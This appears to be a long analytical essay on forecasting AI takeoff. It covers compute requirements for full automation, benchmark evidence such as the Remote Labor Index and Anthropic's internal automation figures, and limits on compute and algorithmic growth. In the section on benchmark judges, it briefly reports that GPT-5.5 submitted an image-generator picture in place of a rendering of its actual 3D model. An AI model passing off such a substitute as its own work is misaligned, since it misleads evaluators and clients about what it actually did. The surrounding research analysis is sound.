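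A single map would show how wide the gap is, but not whether it would be narrower if AGI were easier to train. To learn that, researchers need to know why the hardest tasks are hard. They could train models of several sizes on tasks where feedback arrives after minutes, hours or days, and record how much compute each model needs to reach the same standard. If the compute rises steeply with the delay, a high requirement probably comes from slow feedback on the hardest tasks, and the gap should widen almost one for one with the requirement. If the delay hardly matters, a high requirement is more likely to come from something all tasks share, and it would be better to assume a fixed gap.

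Updating the map as models improve would give another test. If new results raised the estimated requirement for full automation by one order of magnitude, the estimate for the 20% threshold should rise by the same amount under a fixed gap. Davidson's guesses imply a rise of about 0.6 orders of magnitude, and a proportional gap implies 0.65. Researchers could probably use these measurements to distinguish a fixed gap from the other two possibilities, but distinguishing those two from each other would require far more precision than any current estimate has.

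## What today's partial automation says about the requirement

A forecaster can also estimate the full-automation requirement by working backwards from existing systems. She needs their effective compute, the share of cognitive tasks they can do, and an assumption about how much more compute it takes to get from that share to 100%:

> full-automation requirement = effective compute of today's systems × 10^(orders of magnitude still to cross)

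In early 2025, an update to the Full Takeoff Model used this method to lower the requirement from Davidson's 10³⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10³². The lower requirement and newer data on growth in effective compute moved the forecast for full automation from 2040 to about 2030.

### The calculation

The update puts the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, at about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. Meta's Llama 3.1, whose size and training data are public, took roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and threefold yearly progress in algorithms since 2022 raises that to about 5 × 10²⁶. The estimate for o1 is much less reliable because it depends on a number of parameters guessed from the price of using the system.

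The update then estimates that these systems could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, with anything from 1% to 10% plausible. Nobody had measured this share, so the estimate relies mainly on METR tests in which the best systems did about as well on research engineering problems as people who had four hours. As a check, 1% of a $500,000-a-year researcher's work is worth a little over $400 a month, which was a believable price for AI tools at the time, according to the update.

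Davidson estimates that going from automating 1% of tasks to 20% takes two orders of magnitude more compute, and that going from 20% to 100% takes another four. Spreading the first two orders of magnitude evenly over each doubling of the share of tasks automated reproduces the update's result and lets us estimate the remaining compute for other shares.

| Share of tasks that systems of 2024 could do | Orders of magnitude still to cross | Implied requirement (FLOP) |
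|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 10³³ |
| 2.5% | 5.4 | 2 × 10³² |
| 10% | 4.5 | 3 × 10³¹ |
| 20% | 4 | 10³¹ |

An eightfold error in the share, from 2.5% to 20%, changes the requirement by less than one and a half orders of magnitude.

The update measures algorithms against those of 2022. If algorithms also improved threefold a year before then, 2 × 10³² FLOP with 2022 algorithms is equivalent to about 2 × 10³³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Neither the choice of year nor an error in the effective compute of today's systems affects the arrival date, because either one moves the starting point and the requirement by the same factor. The gap between them stays at 5.4 orders of magnitude. Developers would close it in five years, by late 2029, at the 12-fold yearly growth that the update takes from Epoch AI's data.

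### How the forecast moved

The update changed the growth rate and the requirement separately before combining them.

| Settings | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

It then set out three scenarios by hand. Full automation arrives by the end of 2026 in the aggressive scenario, in 2027 or 2028 in the central one, and in 2035 in the conservative one. The mean is about 2030.

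The update also shortened takeoff. The time from 20% to 100% automation of AI research, called "crunch time" in the update, fell from four years to two or three. Faster growth in effective compute is the likely cause, because the gap between the compute needed for 20% and for 100% of tasks stayed at four orders of magnitude, even though the requirement for full automation fell by almost four.

### Paid work

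Better measures of AI's share of work have appeared since. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark of projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark lists 240 projects in 23 fields, with more than 6,000 hours of work, or about 25 hours per project. The Decoder puts their total value at $144,000, an average of $600 each.

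The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) puts the top score at 16.1% in July 2026. Some of the rise may have come from giving the newer agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their drafts.

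This rate could understate the share of tasks AI can do, because a project fails if one part of it falls short, even if the AI did the rest well. It could also overstate the share, because Davidson counts a task only if automating it would be profitable. The Center for AI Safety capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 per project. If every attempt reached the cap, one acceptable project would cost about $950, because getting one takes more than six attempts on average. That cost exceeds the average project's value. But most attempts probably cost less than the cap, and a client who could predict which projects the AI would do well would avoid paying for the failures.

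Fable 5 does much better on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own version, sets human performance at 1,000 Elo points and gives Fable 5 a score of 1,818. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means judges would prefer the model's work to a professional's about 99% of the time, whereas it matches professionals on 16% of projects in the other benchmark.

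Part of the difference may come from Artificial Analysis's use of AI models as judges. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on the Remote Labor Index, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, two to three times as many as people did. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted a picture from an image generator in place of a rendering of its crude 3D model. A judge can discover this only by opening the 3D model. Errors of this size can't explain the whole gap between 16% and 99%, so the tasks probably differ a great deal as well.

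Even a perfect score on either benchmark would fall short of full automation. Brand and Burnham point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, whereas most jobs also involve working out what needs doing.

### Work inside Anthropic

The update's 2.5% refers to AI research, so records from AI companies are a closer match. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

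Over the same period, the volume of code grew so much that the percentage doesn't show how much human work Claude replaced. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of it, people were still writing 1.6 times as much as in 2024, and if it wrote 90%, 0.8 times as much. Much of the additional code did work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Because Davidson fixes his weights at 2020 values, this kind of extra output doesn't raise the automated share.

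Writing code is also only part of AI research. Anthropic finds that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is still much weaker at choosing goals.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers more of the work, using a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides AI research into more than 60 tasks and rates how far AI automates each. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. At level 5, AI works autonomously. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none at level 5.

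Davidson's definition requires AI to be able to replace everyone who does a task. That is closest to level 5, so the automated share would be zero. This is too strict if supervising the AI takes much less time than the task used to. If AI replaced three quarters of the labour at level 4, which covers 26% of the work, and one quarter at level 3, which covers 64%, it would replace about 36% of all labour. The index doesn't report how much labour AI replaces at each level, so it is consistent with either figure and with many in between.

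The ratings are also uncertain. Epoch AI calls its own "quite subjective". Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. METR (2026) found that a staff survey Anthropic had used in a risk report was weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

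*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital instead of labour. These measures would be closer to Davidson's definition because they would show what firms still pay people to do.

### Each figure treated as a share of tasks

If effective compute grew tenfold a year from 10²⁷ FLOP in late 2024, the best systems reached about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP by mid-2026. The next table treats each percentage as if it were the share of tasks that AI can do, and applies the update's distances. Above 20%, it spreads the remaining four orders of magnitude evenly across doublings of the share.

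| Figure treated as the share | Share | Orders of magnitude still to cross | Implied requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, best agent | 16% | 4.2 | 4 × 10³² |
| Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | 26% | 3.3 | 7 × 10³¹ |
| Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | 80% | 0.6 | 10²⁹ |
| Anthropic's AI research where Claude at least collaborates | 90% | 0.3 | 5 × 10²⁸ |

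The results differ by almost four orders of magnitude, although every row describes AI in the same few months. At tenfold yearly growth, full automation is more than four years away according to the first row and about three months away according to the last.

The first two rows are near what the update forecast. Its central scenario had AI doing at least 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025 and 20% by the end of 2026. The Remote Labor Index and the share of work that Claude leads were both well below 10% at the turn of the year, and both came close to 20% or passed it by August. The forecast has done fairly well if either figure measures what the update meant. The aggressive scenario, with full automation by the end of 2026, now looks extremely unlikely. The forecaster has also conceded that data centres for systems trained in 2027 will very likely cost more than the roughly $10 billion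 the update assumed.

The share of work led by Claude rose from 1% to 26% in six months. On the update's curve, that rise takes about 2.7 orders of magnitude of effective compute, so effective compute would have had to grow more than 400-fold in that time. More likely, many tasks were just below level 4 in February and reached it together. Most of the remaining work is at level 3, so the same thing could happen again, and the index could approach 90% while AI still couldn't do the hardest tasks.

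The Remote Labor Index fits the curve better. It rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in eight months. On the curve, that rise should have taken 1.2 orders of magnitude more compute, but tenfold yearly growth provides about 0.7 in that time. The better working conditions might explain the difference, or the curve might rise too slowly below 20%.

### One observation, two unknowns

The share of tasks AI can do today can help locate the 20% threshold, but it gives no direct information about the compute required for full automation. Under the update's assumptions, systems that do 2.5% of tasks at 10²⁷ FLOP imply a 20% threshold of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The requirement for full automation exceeds that threshold by an assumed gap. Davidson considered gaps of one to eight orders of magnitude plausible, which puts the requirement between 2 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP. His original requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP is still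 within that range, but it needs a gap of 7.6 orders of magnitude.

The update also conflicts with Davidson's view that the requirement and the gap shrink together, because it combines a low requirement with a gap of four orders of magnitude. Davidson assumes a gap of three if full automation takes 10³³ FLOP and guesses two to three if it takes 10³⁰. Narrowing the update's gap to three lowers its requirement to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, for which he would guess a slightly narrower gap again. The two estimates become consistent at about 10³¹ FLOP and a gap of 2.7, so the same observation then gives a requirement a factor of 20 below the update's.

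The share of tasks automated from 2024 to 2026 can't by itself determine the requirement, because very different requirements can produce similar shares. In 2023, a reader ran the original model with a requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a gap of two and twice Davidson's value for software returns. In that run, AI did 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and full automation followed in about mid-2028. The update's central scenario has similar shares and almost the same end date, even though its requirement is nearly 700 times as high, because its effective compute grows faster.

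The method also links early arrival to fast takeoff by construction. Once an observation fixes the lower threshold, a lower requirement for full automation means a narrower gap between the two. Suppose AI reached the lower threshold, 20% of tasks, in spring 2026 and effective compute grows tenfold a year. If the gap is one order of magnitude, takeoff lasts one year and full automation comes in 2027. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, takeoff lasts four years and full automation comes in 2030. With a gap of 7.6, takeoff lasts 7.6 years and full automation comes in late 2033.

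If AI has already reached the 20% threshold, a wider gap can only delay full automation. It can no longer bring full automation sooner by making AI useful earlier.

### The curve and the weights

Two forecasters who agree on the share and on the total distance can still disagree about the requirement if they assume different curves between the thresholds. In the table, all three curves cover six orders of magnitude of compute from 1% to 100% of tasks, and today's systems are at 10²⁷ FLOP.

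| Share of tasks | Two orders of magnitude to 20%, then four | Same distance for each doubling of the share | Same distance for each percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2 × 10³² | 6 × 10³¹ | 8 × 10³² |
| 10% | 3 × 10³¹ | 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³² |
| 20% | 10³¹ | 10²⁹ | 7 × 10³¹ |

The last column has the same shape as the curve in Epoch AI's GATE model. The choice of curve changes the requirement by a factor of about 13 at 2.5% and more than 500 at 20%. Progress along the lower part of the curve therefore narrows the estimate only if it also helps to show which curve is right.

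The model's curve is unreliable when AI can do only a small share of tasks. It rises from 0% to 5% of tasks with only about four times as much effective compute, so it can hardly represent a system that does 0.1%. With the update's settings, it implied that 2025 systems could do about 20% of AI research tasks. The forecaster considered this an artefact and expected a smoother rise.

The share of work that AI can do depends on how the work is weighted. The Remote Labor Index counts every project equally, so if the projects AI can do pay half as much as the average, 16% of projects make up 8% of the total value. Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 adjusts for a similar problem by weighting the tasks in each occupation by their importance and by how often Claude succeeds at them. On the update's curve, halving the share adds about half an order of magnitude to the requirement when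 the share is below 20%, but about 1.7 orders of magnitude when it is above 20%.

The update also estimates the requirement for the whole economy from a share of AI research tasks. Davidson expects AI to be able to do perhaps 40% of research tasks when it can do 20% of all tasks. If the same ratio held in 2024, 2.5% of research tasks would correspond to 1.25% of tasks across the economy, and the estimated requirement would rise to about 7 × 10³² FLOP.

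### What current evidence rules out

Developers have had systems trained with roughly 10²⁷ FLOP since late 2024 and still can't automate all cognitive work. Davidson's definition of the requirement allows two to five years of experiments once there is enough compute, so a requirement near that level is unlikely but not yet impossible, and one far below it is very hard to defend. With 2020 algorithms, the equivalent of 10²⁷ FLOP is about 10²⁸, which is also the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor. This isn't evidence against Byrnes's view, because he expects full automation to come from an algorithm nobody has found.

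Anthropic's high figures are also poor estimates of the share of tasks automated. If AI did 80% of AI research tasks and people moved to the rest, research would go at least five times as fast by Davidson's formula, yet Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't believe its research has even doubled in speed. By the same formula, a speed-up of less than two implies a share below 50%, which leaves at least 1.7 orders of magnitude to cross on the update's curve. The share could still be higher, because a shortage of compute for experiments could hold research back even if AI did more than half of the tasks.

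Davidson's original combination of a 10³⁶ FLOP requirement and a gap of four orders of magnitude has also become hard to defend. It puts the 20% threshold at 10³² FLOP, and in the model's code AI can't do any cognitive tasks below about 10³⁰. If today's systems are at 3 × 10²⁸, they shouldn't be able to do any such tasks yet, but human evaluators have accepted some of the freelance projects they completed.

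This conclusion depends on the estimate of today's effective compute. Epoch AI now estimates that algorithms are improving tenfold a year. If they have improved at that rate since 2022, instead of threefold a year, the best systems could be at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Under Davidson's original settings, they could then do about 5% of tasks. That is below the 16% on the Remote Labor Index, but the weighting of those projects is too uncertain for the difference to rule out his combination outright.

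## How fast effective compute will grow as spending reaches its limits

Effective compute has recently grown about twelvefold a year (1.1 orders of magnitude), largely because developers have kept multiplying their spending, which they can't do indefinitely. If growth slows around 2030, a low compute requirement for full automation shortens takeoff even if the gap between the requirements for partial and full automation stays the same, because developers cross that gap while growth is still fast.

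### Crossing the gap before or after the slowdown

Suppose effective compute grows by 1.1 orders of magnitude a year until the start of 2030 and by 0.4 a year afterwards. The lower rate is the one in Davidson's simple model once the largest training run can't take a bigger share of the world's chips. A gap of three orders of magnitude then takes 2.7 years to cross before the slowdown and 7.5 years after it. If AI reaches the 20% threshold exactly one year before the slowdown, takeoff lasts 5.75 years:

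> 1 year × 1.1 + 4.75 years × 0.4 = 3 orders of magnitude

The next table applies the same growth rates to different requirements and keeps the gap at three. It assumes that the best systems reach 10²⁹ FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms, at the start of 2027, which is roughly what tenfold yearly growth from 10²⁷ in late 2024 would produce.

| Full-automation requirement (FLOP) | AI reaches the 20% threshold | Full automation | Takeoff time (years) |
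|---|---|---|---|
| 10³² | 2027 | 2029 | 2.7 |
| 10³³ | 2027 | 2031 | 3.8 |
| 10³⁴ | 2028 | 2034 | 5.4 |
| 10³⁵ | 2029 | 2036 | 7.0 |
| 10³⁶ | 2031 | 2039 | 7.5 |
| 10³⁸ | 2036 | 2044 | 7.5 |

The compute requirement for full automation affects takeoff time only if it is between about 2 × 10³² and 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP, because growth in effective compute then slows partway through takeoff. In that range, each extra order of magnitude lengthens takeoff by 1.6 years, since developers have to cover one more order of magnitude at the slower rate. Outside it, the requirement changes only the arrival date. If growth slowed gradually, a wider range of requirements would affect takeoff time, but each extra order of magnitude would add less.

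The range's position is uncertain because it depends on how much algorithms improve before spending levels off. If they improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, effective compute grows by about 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, and the range rises to 10³⁴–10³⁷ FLOP.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized this reasoning in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AGI would probably arrive within about a decade or else much later, because the 2020s combine several one-time gains. Developers can only once raise the cost of a training cluster from millions of dollars to hundreds of billions and switch to chips designed for AI. Funding and staffing for research on AI algorithms also can't keep growing at the same pace. His argument is mainly about when AGI will arrive, but the same slowdown would lengthen any takeoff that began after these gains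 ran out.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, growth in compute slows only a little before AI automates coding. Lifland explains in the AXRP interview that this is because the scenario reaches that point in two years.

### Where the recent growth came from

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying these two rates also gives roughly fivefold growth. Spending contributes 0.54 orders of magnitude a year and better chips 0.17, so spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in physical compute. Threefold yearly progress in algorithms adds almost 0.5 orders of magnitude, which brings the growth in effective compute close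 to the 1.1 in the example.

Developers have used some of the money to train for longer. According to Epoch AI, the length of leading training runs has grown about 40% a year since 2020, but runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029.

The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* compares the hardware that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with a site for OpenAI due in 2026 and finds that computing speed rises about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. Combined with 1.4-fold annual growth in training time, this gives the fivefold annual growth in training compute. When runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow only about 3.5-fold a year unless developers add chips faster.

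Training compute could already be growing more slowly than the trend suggests. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but Epoch has had limited data on closed models since early 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest systems.

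### Money, chips and power

The leading developers' total compute is easier to track, and its growth hasn't slowed much so far. The data centres that OpenAI uses had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more work per watt, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in each of those two years. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that compute spending has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

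OpenAI plans to continue at close to this pace. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI also forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold.

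The world's supply of chips is growing more slowly than these companies' compute. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant.

A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's total only if its share of that total rises. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If Google, Meta and xAI also expand quickly, the leading developers will sooner reach the point where their compute can grow only as fast as the world's.

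Quadrupling it every year would then require investment in chips and data centres to more than double each year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion, though some of it pays for leases and power contracts for future capacity. Epoch AI expects total AI investment to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. AI investment already takes up most of the cloud companies' operating profits. If investment were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled every year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

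Building times could slow growth even if investors have the money. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long each kind of expansion takes:

| What a developer needs | Typical investment in compute | Time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| A very large data centre with its own power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
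| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting AI. Investors who want to see returns from one stage before paying for the next therefore have to wait longer each time. By this estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

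The added delay could be much shorter. Epoch AI considers four months per tenfold increase plausible, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. The estimate also assumes that OpenAI's compute, measured in dollars, would grow 2.2-fold a year without delays, but the company has since planned to triple its spending in one year. Longer building times may still slow growth later, when developers need new factories.

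A reasonable central guess is that limits on chip production will slow the growth of training compute around 2030, though the slowdown could easily come a year or more earlier. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that chip production would allow a training run of about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level in mid-2025, it would reach the bottom of that range in late 2028, the central estimate in early 2030 and the top in early 2031.

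### The share that goes into final training runs

A developer can postpone the slowdown in training compute growth by taking compute from other uses. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, about $500 million, or 9.6%, went to the runs that produced released models. The shares at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest of the three companies' spending went mainly to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

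OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If final training runs still took about 10% of the research half, they used about 5% of the company's total. Raising their share of research compute to 50% would make them five times as large, which is about one year of growth at the recent rate.

This reserve lasts longer if the company's total compute grows faster. If the total grows 2.2-fold a year, the share for final runs has to rise about 2.3-fold a year to keep their compute growing fivefold, and it reaches 50% after two years. If the total keeps growing fourfold a year, the reserve lasts about seven years. But customers want more computing power than the industry has, and taking compute from experiments could slow the search for better algorithms.

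A single training run could also still use a larger share of the world's chips, which is how Davidson expects a low compute requirement to speed up takeoff. The equivalent of about 16 million Nvidia H100 chips was probably in operation at the end of 2025. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, they could perform 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year. Training Grok 4 took 0.1% of that amount. Under Davidson's ceiling of 10%, a single run could use about 100 times that share.

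The same calculation for 2022, using Lohn's estimate for separate graphics processors, gives almost three orders of magnitude. The room has shrunk by less than one since then because the supply of chips grew about 25-fold in three years, compared with the fivefold growth Davidson expected by 2030. Both totals are rough, and developers may have trained larger systems than Grok 4 without disclosing it. Still, a takeoff that began soon could probably get a considerable boost from this room, although a single developer would have to outbid its rivals for the chips.

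### Why algorithms may slow down too

A slowdown in spending would reduce growth in effective compute to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year only if algorithms also improved more slowly. If spending on the largest training run stopped growing completely, better chips would still add 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, and a threefold annual improvement in algorithms would add 0.48. At the combined rate of 0.65, developers would cross a gap of three orders of magnitude in 4.6 years.

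They might, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which take compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, describe this with a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

> speed of algorithmic improvement ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

*A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the compute available for experiments. The parameter λ describes how much additional experiments help, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If experimental compute grows at a constant rate, algorithmic progress soon settles at a constant rate too:

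> growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experimental compute

Halving the growth of experimental compute therefore halves the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Whitfill and colleagues combine this with the growth of AI's time horizon on METR's software tasks. They assume that the horizon depends on effective training compute, and that compute for training and for experiments grows at the same rate. Both compute and the horizon grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, this requires each tenfold increase in effective compute to lengthen the horizon by the same factor. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of physical compute, so halving compute growth also halves the horizon's growth.

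The researchers tested that condition on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Each family contains models of several sizes trained with the same methods, so differences within a family mainly reflect compute. Across about four orders of magnitude of training compute, each tenfold increase lengthened the horizon about 2.8-fold. A single slope for both families and all the benchmarks explained 91% of the variation within each series of results, or 95% after an adjustment for models whose amount of training data didn't suit their size.

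The fit is good, but the evidence comes from only two model families, Qwen and Llama. Whitfill and colleagues inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from other benchmarks and measured the Llama models less carefully than METR normally does. The gains also levelled off slightly among the largest models. The researchers don't consider the result decisive and note that other theories could predict the same straight line.

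OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending, which the press reported in September 2025, has compute growing at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. With this forecast as input, the model projects that AI that completes month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

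The delay is longer for the harder milestone because more of the progress towards it comes after the slowdown. A slowdown would also delay full automation more than partial automation, which would lengthen takeoff. If the levelling off among the largest models is real, the delays are longer still, and AI that succeeds at week-long tasks half the time would arrive seven years late instead of two.

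The weakest assumption is that algorithmic progress depends only on compute, not on researchers, which rules out a software feedback loop. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human labour, using estimates for OpenAI in which labour makes up about two thirds of research input and staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

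The next table shows what each assumption implies if spending on compute stops growing. Compute for both training and experiments then grows by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, down from 0.70.

| What algorithmic progress depends on | Algorithms (orders of magnitude a year) | Effective compute (orders of magnitude a year) | Years to cross a gap of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither compute nor staff: it stays threefold a year | 0.48 | 0.65 | 4.6 |
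| Compute and a growing human staff | 0.25 | 0.42 | 7.1 |
| Compute alone | 0.12 | 0.29 | 10.3 |

The middle row is close to the 0.4 in the opening example. Even in the first row, takeoff lasts almost two years longer than it would before the slowdown. But the middle row assumes only people do the research. If AI does much of it, research labour could grow far more than 1.6-fold a year, and algorithms might improve faster even while compute grows slowly.

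### Whether automation would pay for more compute

The size of today's economy limits spending, but AI could make the economy larger. In Epoch AI's GATE model, AI raises output, part of the extra output pays for more compute, and investment responds to expected returns. With its median settings, GATE predicts AGI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project.

Investors are much more cautious than GATE implies they should be. In the model, it would be best to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, about 25 times actual annual investment. Epoch AI itself calls this figure dubious. Nobody knows what the returns will be, so investors are more likely to pay for one tenfold expansion at a time and check the results. When OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

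However, investment responds to revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company signed contracts for several more gigawatts of capacity in April.

If investment rises sharply as AI becomes more useful, a high compute requirement would not make takeoff much longer. The $10 trillion a year that AI could add to world output at the 20% threshold would justify far more investment than today's. Suppose AI reaches that threshold after 2030, and the new investment raises growth in effective compute from 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. Developers would then cross a gap of three orders of magnitude in 3.75 years instead of 7.5, only about a year longer than at the growth rate before the slowdown. A high requirement would still delay AGI, because growth would stay slow until AI was useful enough to attract the money.

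The growth of effective compute depends on how quickly investors can turn money into chips. A factory that takes four or five years to build can't contribute to a three-year takeoff if investors order it only when AI reaches the 20% threshold. They could order factories before then to shorten the wait, but they would have to commit hundreds of billions of dollars while the returns were still uncertain. They could also upgrade existing factories in about two years, or outbid other users for existing chips. GATE does not model these delays in much detail.

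## How far software can improve on a fixed stock of compute

Developers can do little to expand the supply of chips during a takeoff of two or three years, so takeoff speed depends heavily on how much software can improve on the chips they already have. If AI researchers can keep finding better algorithms without more hardware, takeoff could be fast even if full automation requires a lot of compute and arrives after compute growth has slowed. If better algorithms need ever larger experiments or training runs, software progress slows along with compute growth, and takeoff speed still depends on how much compute full automation requires.

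### Estimates of software returns

On fixed hardware, the software feedback loop accelerates if software returns (*r*) are above 1, provided that research needs only labour. Nobody can observe *r* directly, but if algorithms and research effort have both grown at steady rates, it is the ratio of the two:

> r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate this ratio at about 1 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They assume that algorithms improve threefold a year and that research effort also triples. They treat research effort as an average of its inputs, weighted by what developers spend on each, and they base its growth on staff at leading AI companies, which has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's AI computing capacity, which has grown about 3.3-fold. Their estimate of the ratio is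 close to Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2, and Epoch AI finds that published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

Much of the uncertainty is about how fast algorithms improve. Researchers usually estimate this by comparing how much compute older and newer models needed to reach the same score. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, put progress at threefold a year, and a December 2025 study by Ho and colleagues put it at sixfold. Epoch AI lists these estimates and others by Scher and by Whitfill and colleagues. The last column of the table applies the ratio above to each estimate.

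| Estimate | Improvement per year | Range | r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 1.5–64 | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3 times | 2–40 | 1.0 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 2–50 | 1.6 |
| Epoch AI's own guess, 2026 | 10 times | 2–50 | 2.1 |
| Scher's overall guess, 2025 | 20 times | 2–200 | 2.7 |

Twofold progress would imply an *r* of 0.6 and fiftyfold progress an *r* of 3.6, so the ranges allow anything from a loop that slows down to one that accelerates very sharply. The data are sparse. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply that algorithms improve more than 200-million-fold a year.

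Statistical models avoid such absurd results, but they need strong assumptions. Ho's model assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could reduce one of Ho's estimates of the rate of progress by up to a factor of nine. Developers also publish too little for anyone to estimate well the contribution of post-training, the further training that turns a language model into a useful assistant or reasoner.

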